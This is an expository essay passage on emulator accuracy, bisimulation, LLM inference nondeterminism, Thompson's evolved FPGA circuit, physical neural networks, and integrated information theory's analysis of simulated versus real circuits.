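Such faults can stay hidden for a long time. *State of Emulation II* (Near, 2007) reported that bsnes, Near's emulator for the later Super Nintendo (SNES), ran all of the console's roughly 3,000 commercial games with no known bugs. Near still held that nobody could verify a perfect emulator, because testers might never trigger the event that exposes a fault. *Why Accuracy Matters* (2011), which Near published under the name byuu, gives the example of the game Speedy Gonzales. Its last level, about two hours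 in, has a switch that the player must hit. Hitting it froze the game on every SNES emulator of the time except bsnes.

Programs can also work on the emulator and fail on the real machine. Fans who designed new levels for Super Mario World added music with a tool that its makers had tested on an inexact emulator. The console's sound chip stores echoes in memory, but the emulator left that out, so nobody noticed that the tool's echoes were impossibly long. On a real console, the echoes overwrote the sound program and crashed the game. According to *Why Accuracy Matters*, half of the more than one thousand modified versions of the game on one fan site did not run on the real console.

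Ars Technica's *Accuracy takes power* (2011) gives a rule of thumb that making an emulator twice as accurate makes it about half as fast. In 2007, bsnes still drew the picture line by line, whereas the console draws it dot by dot. Near calculated that drawing by dots would require switching between two emulated chips over ten million times a second. On a mid-range computer of the time, the switching alone would have taken 1.2 seconds for every second of play.

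### Matching every step

Computer scientists have a precise relation for machines that can match each other's every step, called bisimulation. Suppose that each state of a machine shows some output and that inputs move the machine from state to state. A bisimulation between two machines is a list of pairs (p, q), with p a state of the first machine and q a state of the second. Every pair on the list must meet these conditions:

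- p and q show the same output.
- If an input can take p to a state p′, the same input can take q to some state q′ such that (p′, q′) is also on the list.
- The same holds in the other direction, from q to p.

Two machines are bisimilar if their starting states form a pair on such a list.

One lamp has two states, Off and On. Pressing its button switches between them, and waiting changes nothing. A second lamp has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and is lit only in state 1. A press takes it from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 1. The proposed list of paired states is (Off, 0), (On, 1) and (Off, 2).

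| Pair | Output | After a press | After waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Off, 0) | both dark | (On, 1) | (Off, 0) |
| (On, 1) | both lit | (Off, 2) | (On, 1) |
| (Off, 2) | both dark | (On, 1) | (Off, 2) |

Every pair in the last two columns is on the list, so the lamps are bisimilar. These six checks cover every sequence of presses and waits, however long. Now suppose the second lamp has a fault, and a press in state 2 leaves it in state 2. A press then takes the pair (Off, 2) to (On, 2), where the first lamp is lit and the second is dark, so the lamps first differ on the third press.

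Two machines can be bisimilar and still differ inside. When the current state and the input determine the next state, as in both lamps, bisimulation amounts to input-output equivalence. To compare the inner parts as well, we have to count them as output. For an instruction-level emulator, those parts are the registers and memory. A cycle-level emulator must also match the signals on the processor's external wires, and a transistor-level simulation must match those on every wire in the chip.

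Whether the two machines match also depends on what counts as a step. A laptop carries out many instructions of its own for each 6502 instruction it emulates. One can treat the whole batch as a single step, or use a looser relation called stutter bisimulation, in which one step may match several. An emulator can therefore match the NES processor at the end of every instruction without matching it at the end of every cycle. Matching only at the end of each instruction is not accurate enough to run the game Bill & Ted correctly.

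### Why small voltage differences do not matter

The voltages in a real chip vary slightly, even when it repeats the same operation. Emulators can ignore this variation because engineers design digital chips so that small voltage differences do not change the logical state. In one common standard for 5-volt chips, a component sending a 0 must keep its output below 0.4 volts, while the receiving component treats anything below 0.8 volts as a 0. A component sending a 1 must output at least 2.4 volts, and the receiver treats anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. The receiver therefore still reads the correct value when interference shifts the voltage by up to 0.4 volts.

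The receiving component then sends out its own result within the stricter limits, so if a 0 arrives at 0.7 volts, that error does not add to the next one. The clock similarly protects against small timing differences, because the chip stores a value only after the voltages have had time to settle.

Small disturbances in a digital chip shrink at every gate, unlike those in the atmosphere, which grow. A simulation that tracks only 0s and 1s can therefore follow the chip for billions of steps without drifting from it.

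The protection can fail when a program uses a chip in a way its designers did not intend. One unsupported 6502 instruction, hexadecimal 8B, makes the chip read from a register and write to it at the same time. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* describes the outcome as an analogue problem that depends on the individual chip, the power supply and the temperature. Given identical inputs, the processor of one Atari 65XE returned 70 when cold, later 102, and 110 once warm. The transistor-level simulation treats each transistor as a simple switch, so it cannot predict these changes. Some unusual circuits rely on analogue effects to work normally, but ordinary 6502 programs do not need this instruction.

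### What an emulator leaves out

An emulated chip has no temperature and draws no current. The laptop running it has a temperature and draws current, but measuring them doesn't show how hot the original chip would get. This doesn't matter to someone playing an emulated game, but it does to an engineer choosing a battery or a cooling fan. It also matters for security, because attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from small changes in a chip's power use. A tester could get every correct answer from an emulated bank card and still not learn that the real card leaks its key.

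Emulators also leave out the physical differences between individual machines. Near points out that consoles can give different outputs for the same inputs because their components and clock crystals are not identical. Emulator authors usually choose an average clock speed and fixed starting contents for the memory. According to NESdev Wiki's *Tricky-to-emulate games*, Final Fantasy and some other games generate random events from the memory's contents at power-on. An emulator that always starts with the same contents can therefore produce the same "random" events every time. No emulator can match every console more closely than the consoles match each other, so a fair standard is whether the emulator differs from a given console more than a second console would.

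Ars Technica reports that most software seems to run normally even when its timing is off by as much as 20 percent. The game Battletoads is an exception. It briefly turns off the display to gain time for loading graphics. If the emulated processor and picture are too far out of step when the display comes back on, the game hangs, usually as the first stage begins. Timing matters even more when a program controls something physical. An emulated brake controller would be useless in a car if it gave every correct command half a second late.

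### One language model, run a thousand times

An AI language model is a program too. It consists of billions of numbers called weights, set during training, and code that uses them to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The code normally chooses the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the code always picks the token with the highest score, so the same weights and prompt should produce the same text every time.

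In practice, a computer and its imitation often behave differently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment that ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, partway through the sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

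The cause is rounding, not stray voltages, since the chips did their arithmetic correctly. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

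Thinking Machines Lab found that the standard code for generating text with a language model doesn't depend on which of a graphics chip's many cores finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result every time. The changing order therefore has another cause in this case, although engineers often blame it on the cores, which may finish their work in a different order on each run.

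To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the code may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. That changes the order of the additions and hence the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. So the answer one person gets can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

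For most tokens this makes no difference, because the leading score is well ahead. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two texts can go on to differ much more.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation by rewriting the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The count of 80 comes from one model and one prompt, and other prompts may produce more or less variation. The new code is also slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new code and 26 seconds with the standard code.

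Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If the input includes every user's requests, the same input always gives the same output. A single user controls only one of those requests, so that user can see different outputs for the same request. When an agent runs on such a server, the function f from its history to its next action has a hidden extra input, the server's load.

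Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour on real hardware, because the code, the type of chip and the batch size also affect the result. The effects can go beyond a change of wording. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, often with one program generating the answers and another using them to update the weights. Even with the same weights, the two programs may round differently, so the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being updated. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on maths problems this way, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the mismatch statistically or made the two programs agree to the last bit.

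The variation also affects testing, because one run at temperature 0 shows only one of the texts a model may produce. In the Feynman experiment, the difference at the 103rd token was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. But only 8 runs in 1,000 produced the rarer wording, so someone who tried the prompt once would almost certainly have missed it.

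## A circuit evolved on a physical chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an automatic search to design a circuit on a real digital chip, without the usual rules that keep small voltage differences harmless. The circuit worked with unusually few parts, but it relied on physical effects that do not appear in any diagram of its logic.

### Breeding the circuit

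Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, exchange signals with its four neighbours, and pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, with one input and one output. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are about 10⁵⁴² such strings, and none of them could damage the chip.

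The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the wave, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to cross a cell, so a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by at most half a microsecond, while the 10 kHz wave stays high for 50 microseconds at a time.

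The search used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by a process modelled on natural selection. It started from 50 random strings and tested each one on the chip. To make the next generation, it kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others, giving higher-ranked parents more offspring. It usually combined the strings of two parents and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

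In each test, the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. A separate device added up the output voltage over each burst to give a reading. The score was

score = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ · (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |.

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that a wire from input to output would score zero. Even a slight increase in the difference between the average voltages for the two tones raises the score. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, had failed.

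Each test took about five seconds. At that rate, 5,000 generations of 50 circuits take two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three. The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very irregular waves |
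| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |

By generation 220, the output contained a ripple faster than the chip's logic could switch. The cells were behaving as amplifiers, with voltages between logic 0 and logic 1, which a digital designer would have prevented. The output switched polarity somewhere between generations 1,400 and 2,800, but this did not affect the score, which ignores the sign of the difference.

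### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which cells affected the output, Thompson first traced the wires back from it, which ruled out about half of the cells. A program then picked cells at random and clamped each one, fixing its output at 0 or 1. It released the cell if the score fell and otherwise left it clamped. This is the same kind of intervention as holding y at 0 in the two-bit machine. Some cells individually had too little effect to show up in the score, so Thompson also watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

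Only 32 cells had to stay unclamped, and some of these had no wired path to the output. Clamping those in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Clamping another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no neighbour used that cell's output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs a nearby wire.

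Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later found that all the unwired cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. When they simulated this part of the circuit and changed the delays on those paths, the output degraded much as it had when they interfered with the cells on the chip. The unwired cells therefore seem to matter because they slightly change the timing of signals passing nearby.

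### What the logic diagram leaves out

A simulation of the logic diagram stores a 0 or 1 for each cell and updates it according to the wiring. Clamping an unwired cell in this simulation would have no effect. More seriously, the simulation could not distinguish the two tones.

Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit responds to how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. According to the logic diagram, a high input brings all the feedback loops to rest within a few tens of nanoseconds, and they stay at rest until the input drops. A logic simulation would therefore be in the same state after 50 microseconds as after 500, and would do the same thing next for both tones. Yet the real circuit gives the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, so it must store the length of the pulse somewhere that the diagram does not show.

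The real chip also appeared inactive during the pulse. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and probes detected no circulating signal. Thompson and Layzell's best guess was that charge slowly built up in, or drained from, a parasitic capacitance, an unintended store of charge formed by the chip's materials. They ruled out several alternatives, including the chip heating itself, but never identified the effect.

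The circuit's ancestry also shows that the logic diagram was incomplete. The first ancestor that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. They differed only in details that should not affect the logic, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

Thompson and Layzell tried to reproduce the final circuit in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator, using many different delays and parasitic capacitances. The simulated circuit never did the task. They then built the circuit from separate small chips, imitating the FPGA's gates and their relative delays, and that did not work either.

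The failed rebuild is as informative as the failed simulation because the rebuild had real gates and voltages. In Brinz's terms, it could duplicate the original relative to a model of gates and delays, but the original relied on something outside that model. The physical parts did not help because they were not the ones that stored the length of the pulse.

A more detailed simulation could in principle include the missing effect, which is presumably ordinary electronics. Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had already warned in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that simulating semiconductor physics in such detail might not be feasible. Computers are much faster now, but someone would still have to measure the stray properties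 of that particular chip, and attaching a probe to one of its internal signals sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour.

### An accidental radio

Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a circuit board that a computer could rewire through a network of switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the circuit was to be made from ten transistors and no capacitors. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reports that ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target.

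Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The scoring also rewarded any strong output to get the search started, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate.

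Several other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. One type worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current leaked to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Whether the iron was on or off, they would start again only if the computer set all the circuit's switches again in the original order. They apparently depended on a charge left behind by that sequence.

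The oscilloscope case is the best evidence that improving a simulation can make it reproduce a physical circuit's behaviour. When the researchers added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked. But a simulation of a successful oscillator did not oscillate, even with all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real circuit. The programmable switches almost certainly contributed to the real circuit's oscillation, but the researchers could not probe the circuitry inside them.

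Bird and Layzell conclude that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can affect the circuit. This is a convincing objection to using simulation to discover such circuits, but a weaker objection to simulating one after it has evolved, when researchers may know which influences to include. Nobody would have put the computers' radio signals into a simulation beforehand, but there was a reason to include them once the circuit had picked them up.

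### The same design on another chip

Thompson's circuit was also sensitive to its position on the chip and its temperature. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the score of the best circuit fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search recovered perfect performance. Thompson and Layzell later found that the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

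The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that occurred in the laboratory during the search. To test it outside that range, Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening. At 43°C, the output for the fast tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts, and at 23.5°C, the output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. Temperature changes the delays and electrical properties that the circuit used to measure time.

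Research of this kind almost stopped when the manufacturer discontinued the chip, because other makers kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it using a cheap modern FPGA whose configuration format others had reverse-engineered. They first made an oscillator by hand, connecting a column of cells in sequence, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model in the same room. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, so the fastest chip was about 6 percent faster than the slowest.

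An evolved oscillator varied far more. On two other chips of the same model it gave no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. On its original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The oscillator recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, it produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

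A fair standard for an emulated games console was that it differ from a given console no more than a second console would. That standard would be very low for an evolved circuit, because the circuit may not work at all on a second chip. The two chips are identical in the manufacturer's logic model, but not in a model detailed enough to explain the evolved circuit. A simulation fitted to measurements of one chip could therefore match that chip's behaviour more closely than another chip from the same factory would.

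Thompson proposed making circuits more robust by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A design would score well only if it worked on all of them. But the search could then no longer exploit properties peculiar to one chip.

### Neural networks made of light

Engineers now deliberately exploit physical effects in physical neural networks, which compute at least partly with continuous physical quantities instead of digital numbers. Like ordinary neural networks, these devices have adjustable weights, but a weight might be an electrical resistance or the amount by which a pixel delays light. Some of the devices copy the arithmetic of a digital network step by step. According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), engineers design others to use whatever computation the material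 performs most naturally, without matching those steps, in the hope of saving time and energy.

The usual way to train such a device is to simulate it, find good weights in the simulation, and copy them to the hardware. Momeni and colleagues note that the simulation can miss noise, misalignment and flaws in the materials. A finer grid makes the simulation more accurate, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the device.

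A network trained in simulation can lose most of its accuracy on a physical device. *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (Oguz, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical device trained to recognise handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s. A laser beam bounced between a mirror and a panel that delayed the light by a different amount at each pixel. One region of the panel showed the digit and two others showed the trained patterns, using several hundred thousand pixels in all. A camera measured the light reaching three areas, and the brightest area gave the answer. With patterns trained on an ideal model of the optics, the network classified 98 percent of test digits correctly in simulation but only 35 percent on the device, where guessing would get about 33 percent. The likely causes were optical parts a few pixels out of place and a slightly distorted beam.

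Oguz and colleagues then fitted their simulation to the device using about 67,000 camera images. Patterns trained on this calibrated model reached 96.3 percent accuracy on the real device. The original failure therefore came from using the wrong simulation, and calibration recovered almost all the lost accuracy. One would hope for the same with Thompson's circuit, but nobody knew which physical effect to model.

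They also trained the network directly on the device, without simulating the optics. Two standard trial-and-error methods reached only about 52 percent. An AI agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 could display test patterns, see the resulting camera images and write programs to design new patterns, but it was not allowed to simulate the light. Starting from the task description alone, it reached 91.1 percent. Three more runs, which had notes or lessons from earlier sessions, reached 89.2, 91.3 and 96.8 percent. The best run matched the calibrated model, but a typical run fell a few points short.

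Another approach uses the device and an imperfect simulation together. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, a 2021 paper, calls it physics-aware training. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) has the device compute the output and uses the simulation only to estimate how changing each weight would change that output. If y is the measured output, θ a weight, L the error to reduce and μ the size of the step, the rule is

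new θ = θ − μ · (∂L/∂y, from the device's output) · (∂y/∂θ, from the simulation).

Suppose a device has one weight, θ, and its output should be 1. The simulation predicts an output of θ, but the real output is 0.8 θ. Training in simulation alone stops at θ = 1, where the device gives 0.8. With the device in the loop, the measured output is 0.2 too low. According to the simulation, raising θ by 0.2 will fix this, but the device then gives 0.96. Another step raises θ by 0.04 and the output to 0.992. The simulation is still wrong about the device, but each new measurement corrects for the error, so the simulated slope only has to point in roughly the right direction.

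In the 2021 tests, training only in simulation improved results slightly for about 300 passes through the data, then made them worse because the errors from each step accumulated. Measuring the device's actual output at every step prevented this.

In *Time-synthetic optical neural networks with stable programmable gain*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured a smaller gap on a device that sends light pulses around two connected loops. They programmed it to multiply by 10×10 matrices. The median match to the intended matrix, where 100 percent is perfect, was 94.8 percent after training in simulation and 98.5 percent after training with measurements from the device. Training with measurements also partly compensated for an optical filter that drifted.

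Simulation can also be accurate from the start when simple formulas describe the parts well. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) compared about 35,000 simulated and measured connections and found a mean squared error of 1.58 × 10⁻⁶ or less for half of them. Comparing individual connections is a weaker test than comparing a whole network's performance, but the result shows that the gap between simulation and hardware need not be large when computing with analogue parts.

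Training on one device raises Thompson's other problem again, since the resulting weights may not suit the next device. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) describes a way to find weights whose performance hardly changes when they are slightly wrong. When the researchers moved these weights to other devices with different randomly generated errors, accuracy stayed at 95.2 percent.

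## A four-gate circuit and the computer that simulates it

Thompson's circuit was hard to simulate because it depended on physical effects that the model left out. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared four connected logic gates, which have no such hidden effects, with a small 117-gate computer that simulates them exactly. Using integrated information theory (IIT), they found that the four gates form one integrated whole and the computer does not. IIT ties consciousness to this kind of integration, so on that theory an ordinary computer could simulate a person's behaviour perfectly, possibly neuron by neuron, without having the person's experience.

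### A table in place of the wires

Each of the four gates, P, Q, R and S, is either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each gate takes a new value determined by the gates that feed it. The circuit has 2⁴ = 16 possible states. Each state leads to exactly one next state, so a table with 16 rows of four bits describes everything the circuit can do.

The computer works by looking up this table. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, that hold the current state of the simulated gates, and program registers that hold the table. A multiplexer, a switch that lets through one of many signals, uses the current state to select the next state from the table. Buffers hold the result until a clock allows the data registers to change. Each simulated step takes eight hardware updates.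 A user can simulate a different set of four gates by loading a different table, without changing the hardware.

Findlay and colleagues also simulated a second target, four cells called W, X, Y and Z that follow a rule known as Rule 110. A cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if all three are 1, if all three are 0, or if only the left neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. If the cells form a ring and only Z is on at the start, the states are

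0001 → 0011 → 0111 → 1101 → 0111 → 1101 → …

In the circuit, W turns on at the third step because of the signals from Z and X, whereas in the computer, W′ turns on because the table's row for 0111 contains 1101. An observer who checks the data registers every eighth update still sees the same states as in the circuit. The states match from any starting state because the table covers all 16.

### Two ways to count to four

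IIT's central measurement is easier to follow in a smaller example. Two devices each have two bits, x and y, and cycle through four states.

| Step | Counter (x, y) | Loop (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the counter, y flips at every step, and x flips whenever y is 1, so y affects x, but x never affects y. In the loop, the new x is the old y, and the new y is the opposite of the old x, so each affects the other. If each device lights a lamp at step 4, nobody watching the lamps can tell which device is which.

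IIT tells them apart by cutting connections and replacing the lost signal with a coin toss. The loss from a cut is

loss = p · log₂(p / p_cut),

where p is the probability that the intact system moves to its next state and p_cut is the probability after the cut. If someone cuts the connection from y to x in the loop, the next x becomes a coin toss. The probability falls from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is 1 bit. Cutting the connection from x to y also costs 1 bit. In the counter, cutting from x to y costs nothing, because x has no effect on y in the first place.

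The system's integrated information, written φs, is the loss from the least damaging cut, after adjusting for how many connections each cut severs. IIT makes the same calculation for the system's past causes and keeps the smaller result. The loop has a positive φs, while the counter's is zero, as it is for any feed-forward system, in which signals never return to where they started. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites similar examples from the IIT literature, including systems with identical whole-system transitions but different φs.

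A set of units is a complex if its φs is higher than that of any set it overlaps. The next step in IIT is to work out what each group of units in a complex specifies about the past and future states of other groups, and how these specifications overlap. Each specification and each overlap has its own integrated information, and Φ is the total. According to IIT, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, and the pattern of specifications and overlaps, called the cause-effect structure, determines what the experience is like.

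### One whole and 24 fragments

The four gates P, Q, R and S form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and divides into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues report that this holds across the system's states.

They attribute the fragmentation largely to bottlenecks. In the circuit, gates act on each other directly, but in the computer P′ can affect Q′ only through machinery that all four registers share. One-way connections have the same effect here as in the counter. If a clock drives the registers and nothing drives the clock, the whole machine can be cut in a way that makes no difference.

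Replacing the first target with the Rule 110 cells changed the target's cause-effect structure substantially. The computer's fragments stayed simple and largely the same, which makes sense because a new program changes the stored bits but not the wiring. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design could simulate anything and would still fragment, though they infer this from the design rather than from measurements of a real processor. The number of possible cuts grows so fast that researchers can generally calculate these quantities in full only for very small networks.

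One can accept all of this without accepting IIT. The circuit's gates act on each other directly, unlike the computer's registers. This is a difference in hardware, which φs quantifies. Comparing the two machines cannot show whether the difference matters for consciousness.

### Why IIT ties experience to hardware

IIT begins with experience, not with brains or behaviour. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties that they consider true of every conceivable experience: it exists for its subject, is specific, is a unified whole, has definite borders, and has internal structure. As an example of unity, a person looking at a room doesn't see the left half separately from the right.

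They then look for a physical counterpart to each property. They define physical existence as cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. So the physical basis of an experience must affect itself in a specific way and as a whole that can't be divided without loss, and it must have a definite set of units and an inner structure. They conclude that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex. On this account, 24 separate complexes can't support one experience, however well the program coordinates them.

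A functionalist can agree that experience is unified but deny that its unity requires hardware of this kind. It may be enough that the system brings left and right together when it reports, remembers and plans. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from experience to physics as an inference to a good explanation, so the theory needs supporting evidence.

Some evidence from brains fits IIT well. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but does not seem essential for consciousness, and its circuits are mostly feed-forward and divided into modules. In deep sleep the brain stays active, but its regions stop affecting one another in the usual way. IIT's supporters also used it to predict that consciousness needs activity that is both varied and integrated. That led to a clinical test in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response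 is. According to Marshall and colleagues, this test is among the most accurate clinical markers of consciousness.

None of this favours hardware over function, though. A brain whose regions have stopped interacting has also stopped doing most of what a waking brain does, so functionalists expect the same results. The clinical test also does not measure φs.

Before the 117-gate computer was described, Tononi and Koch (2015) argued in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated giant star would not bend space-time around the machine. The comparison recalls Searle's rainstorm, but it is a little misleading about IIT. A star's mass depends on how much matter and energy it contains, whereas Φ depends only on how units affect one another, whatever they are made of. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon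 brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. IIT denies this of a brain simulated on an ordinary computer because of how the computer's parts are connected, not because they are silicon. Even for IIT, then, consciousness is an organisational invariant, as long as the organisation is that of the physical units.

IIT also has the awkward implication that each of the computer's 24 fragments should have a minimal experience, because each has a little integrated information of its own. Albantakis replies that any complete theory will count some very simple system as conscious, and that adding a minimum size just to avoid this would be arbitrary. That is a fair point against rival theories, but it doesn't make IIT's conclusion easier to test.

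### The unfolding argument

A better-known objection is that no behavioural experiment could support a theory of this kind. Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog introduced it in 2019 as the unfolding argument. The argument uses the fact that any network with loops can be replaced by one without loops that gives the same outputs, as the unrolled circuit replaced the two-bit machine.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compare two networks. One has four noisy units connected in loops, each of which computes whether it receives an odd or even number of 1s. The other is a feed-forward chain. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later will find exactly the same probabilities in both, yet φs (written φ in the paper) is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. The paper also proves that, for any number of steps chosen in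 advance, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it in this way.

Suppose a feed-forward twin takes the place of a volunteer in an experiment whose brain has loops. Both say "I saw a red square" whenever the screen shows one. According to IIT, the volunteer saw the square but the twin experienced nothing. If scientists believe the twin's report, they must reject IIT. If they don't, they need a reason other than behaviour to believe the volunteer, because the two behave identically. Later work extended the argument to any theory on which changing the mechanism could remove consciousness without changing any response.

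Recording from units inside the networks distinguishes them quickly. He and colleagues calculate that recording one interior unit of the looped network gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials, and that recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. Networks that were not designed to match also commonly behave the same way despite internal differences. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

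Kanai and Ma use this kind of difference to answer the unfolding argument, which they think defeats only theories based on inputs and outputs, or on what a system actually did. But recording a network's interior units reveals its wiring, not its experience. Scientists still need someone's reports to find out which kind of wiring goes with experience.

IIT's supporters answer that the reports should come from healthy adults. Albantakis argues that they can check their reports against their own experience, and that this check would be missing after the replacement. On this view, researchers should establish the theory in people before applying it to machines. This is a reasonable place to start, because each reader can confirm at least one case, their own.

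Loops and functions occur together in human brains, so it is hard to learn from people which of them matters. IIT makes a prediction that seems to separate them. It implies that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, so disabling them should change the experience even if the brain's activity stays the same. Albantakis says researchers are now testing this. However, if people report a change, the activity that produces their reports must have changed, and a functionalist can cite that as the explanation. If they report no change, a defender of IIT has to say that their experience changed without their noticing. The result could still make IIT more or less plausible, but it is unlikely to settle the dispute.

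*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) argues that functionalists have a version of the same problem, because many theories based on function also fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial. A functionalist who counts only inputs and outputs infers consciousness from the same behaviour used to test the theory, so no report could count against it. One who counts internal organisation is challenged by a giant lookup table that behaves identically without that organisation. The unfolding argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer functionalism to IIT.

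### Gates or simulated parts

Functionalists can also question the analysis of the computer. Findlay and colleagues looked for integration among its 117 gates, but the simulation is meant to reproduce four parts, and those parts influence one another as the program runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had already focused on criticising the claim that a digitally simulated brain lacks consciousness.

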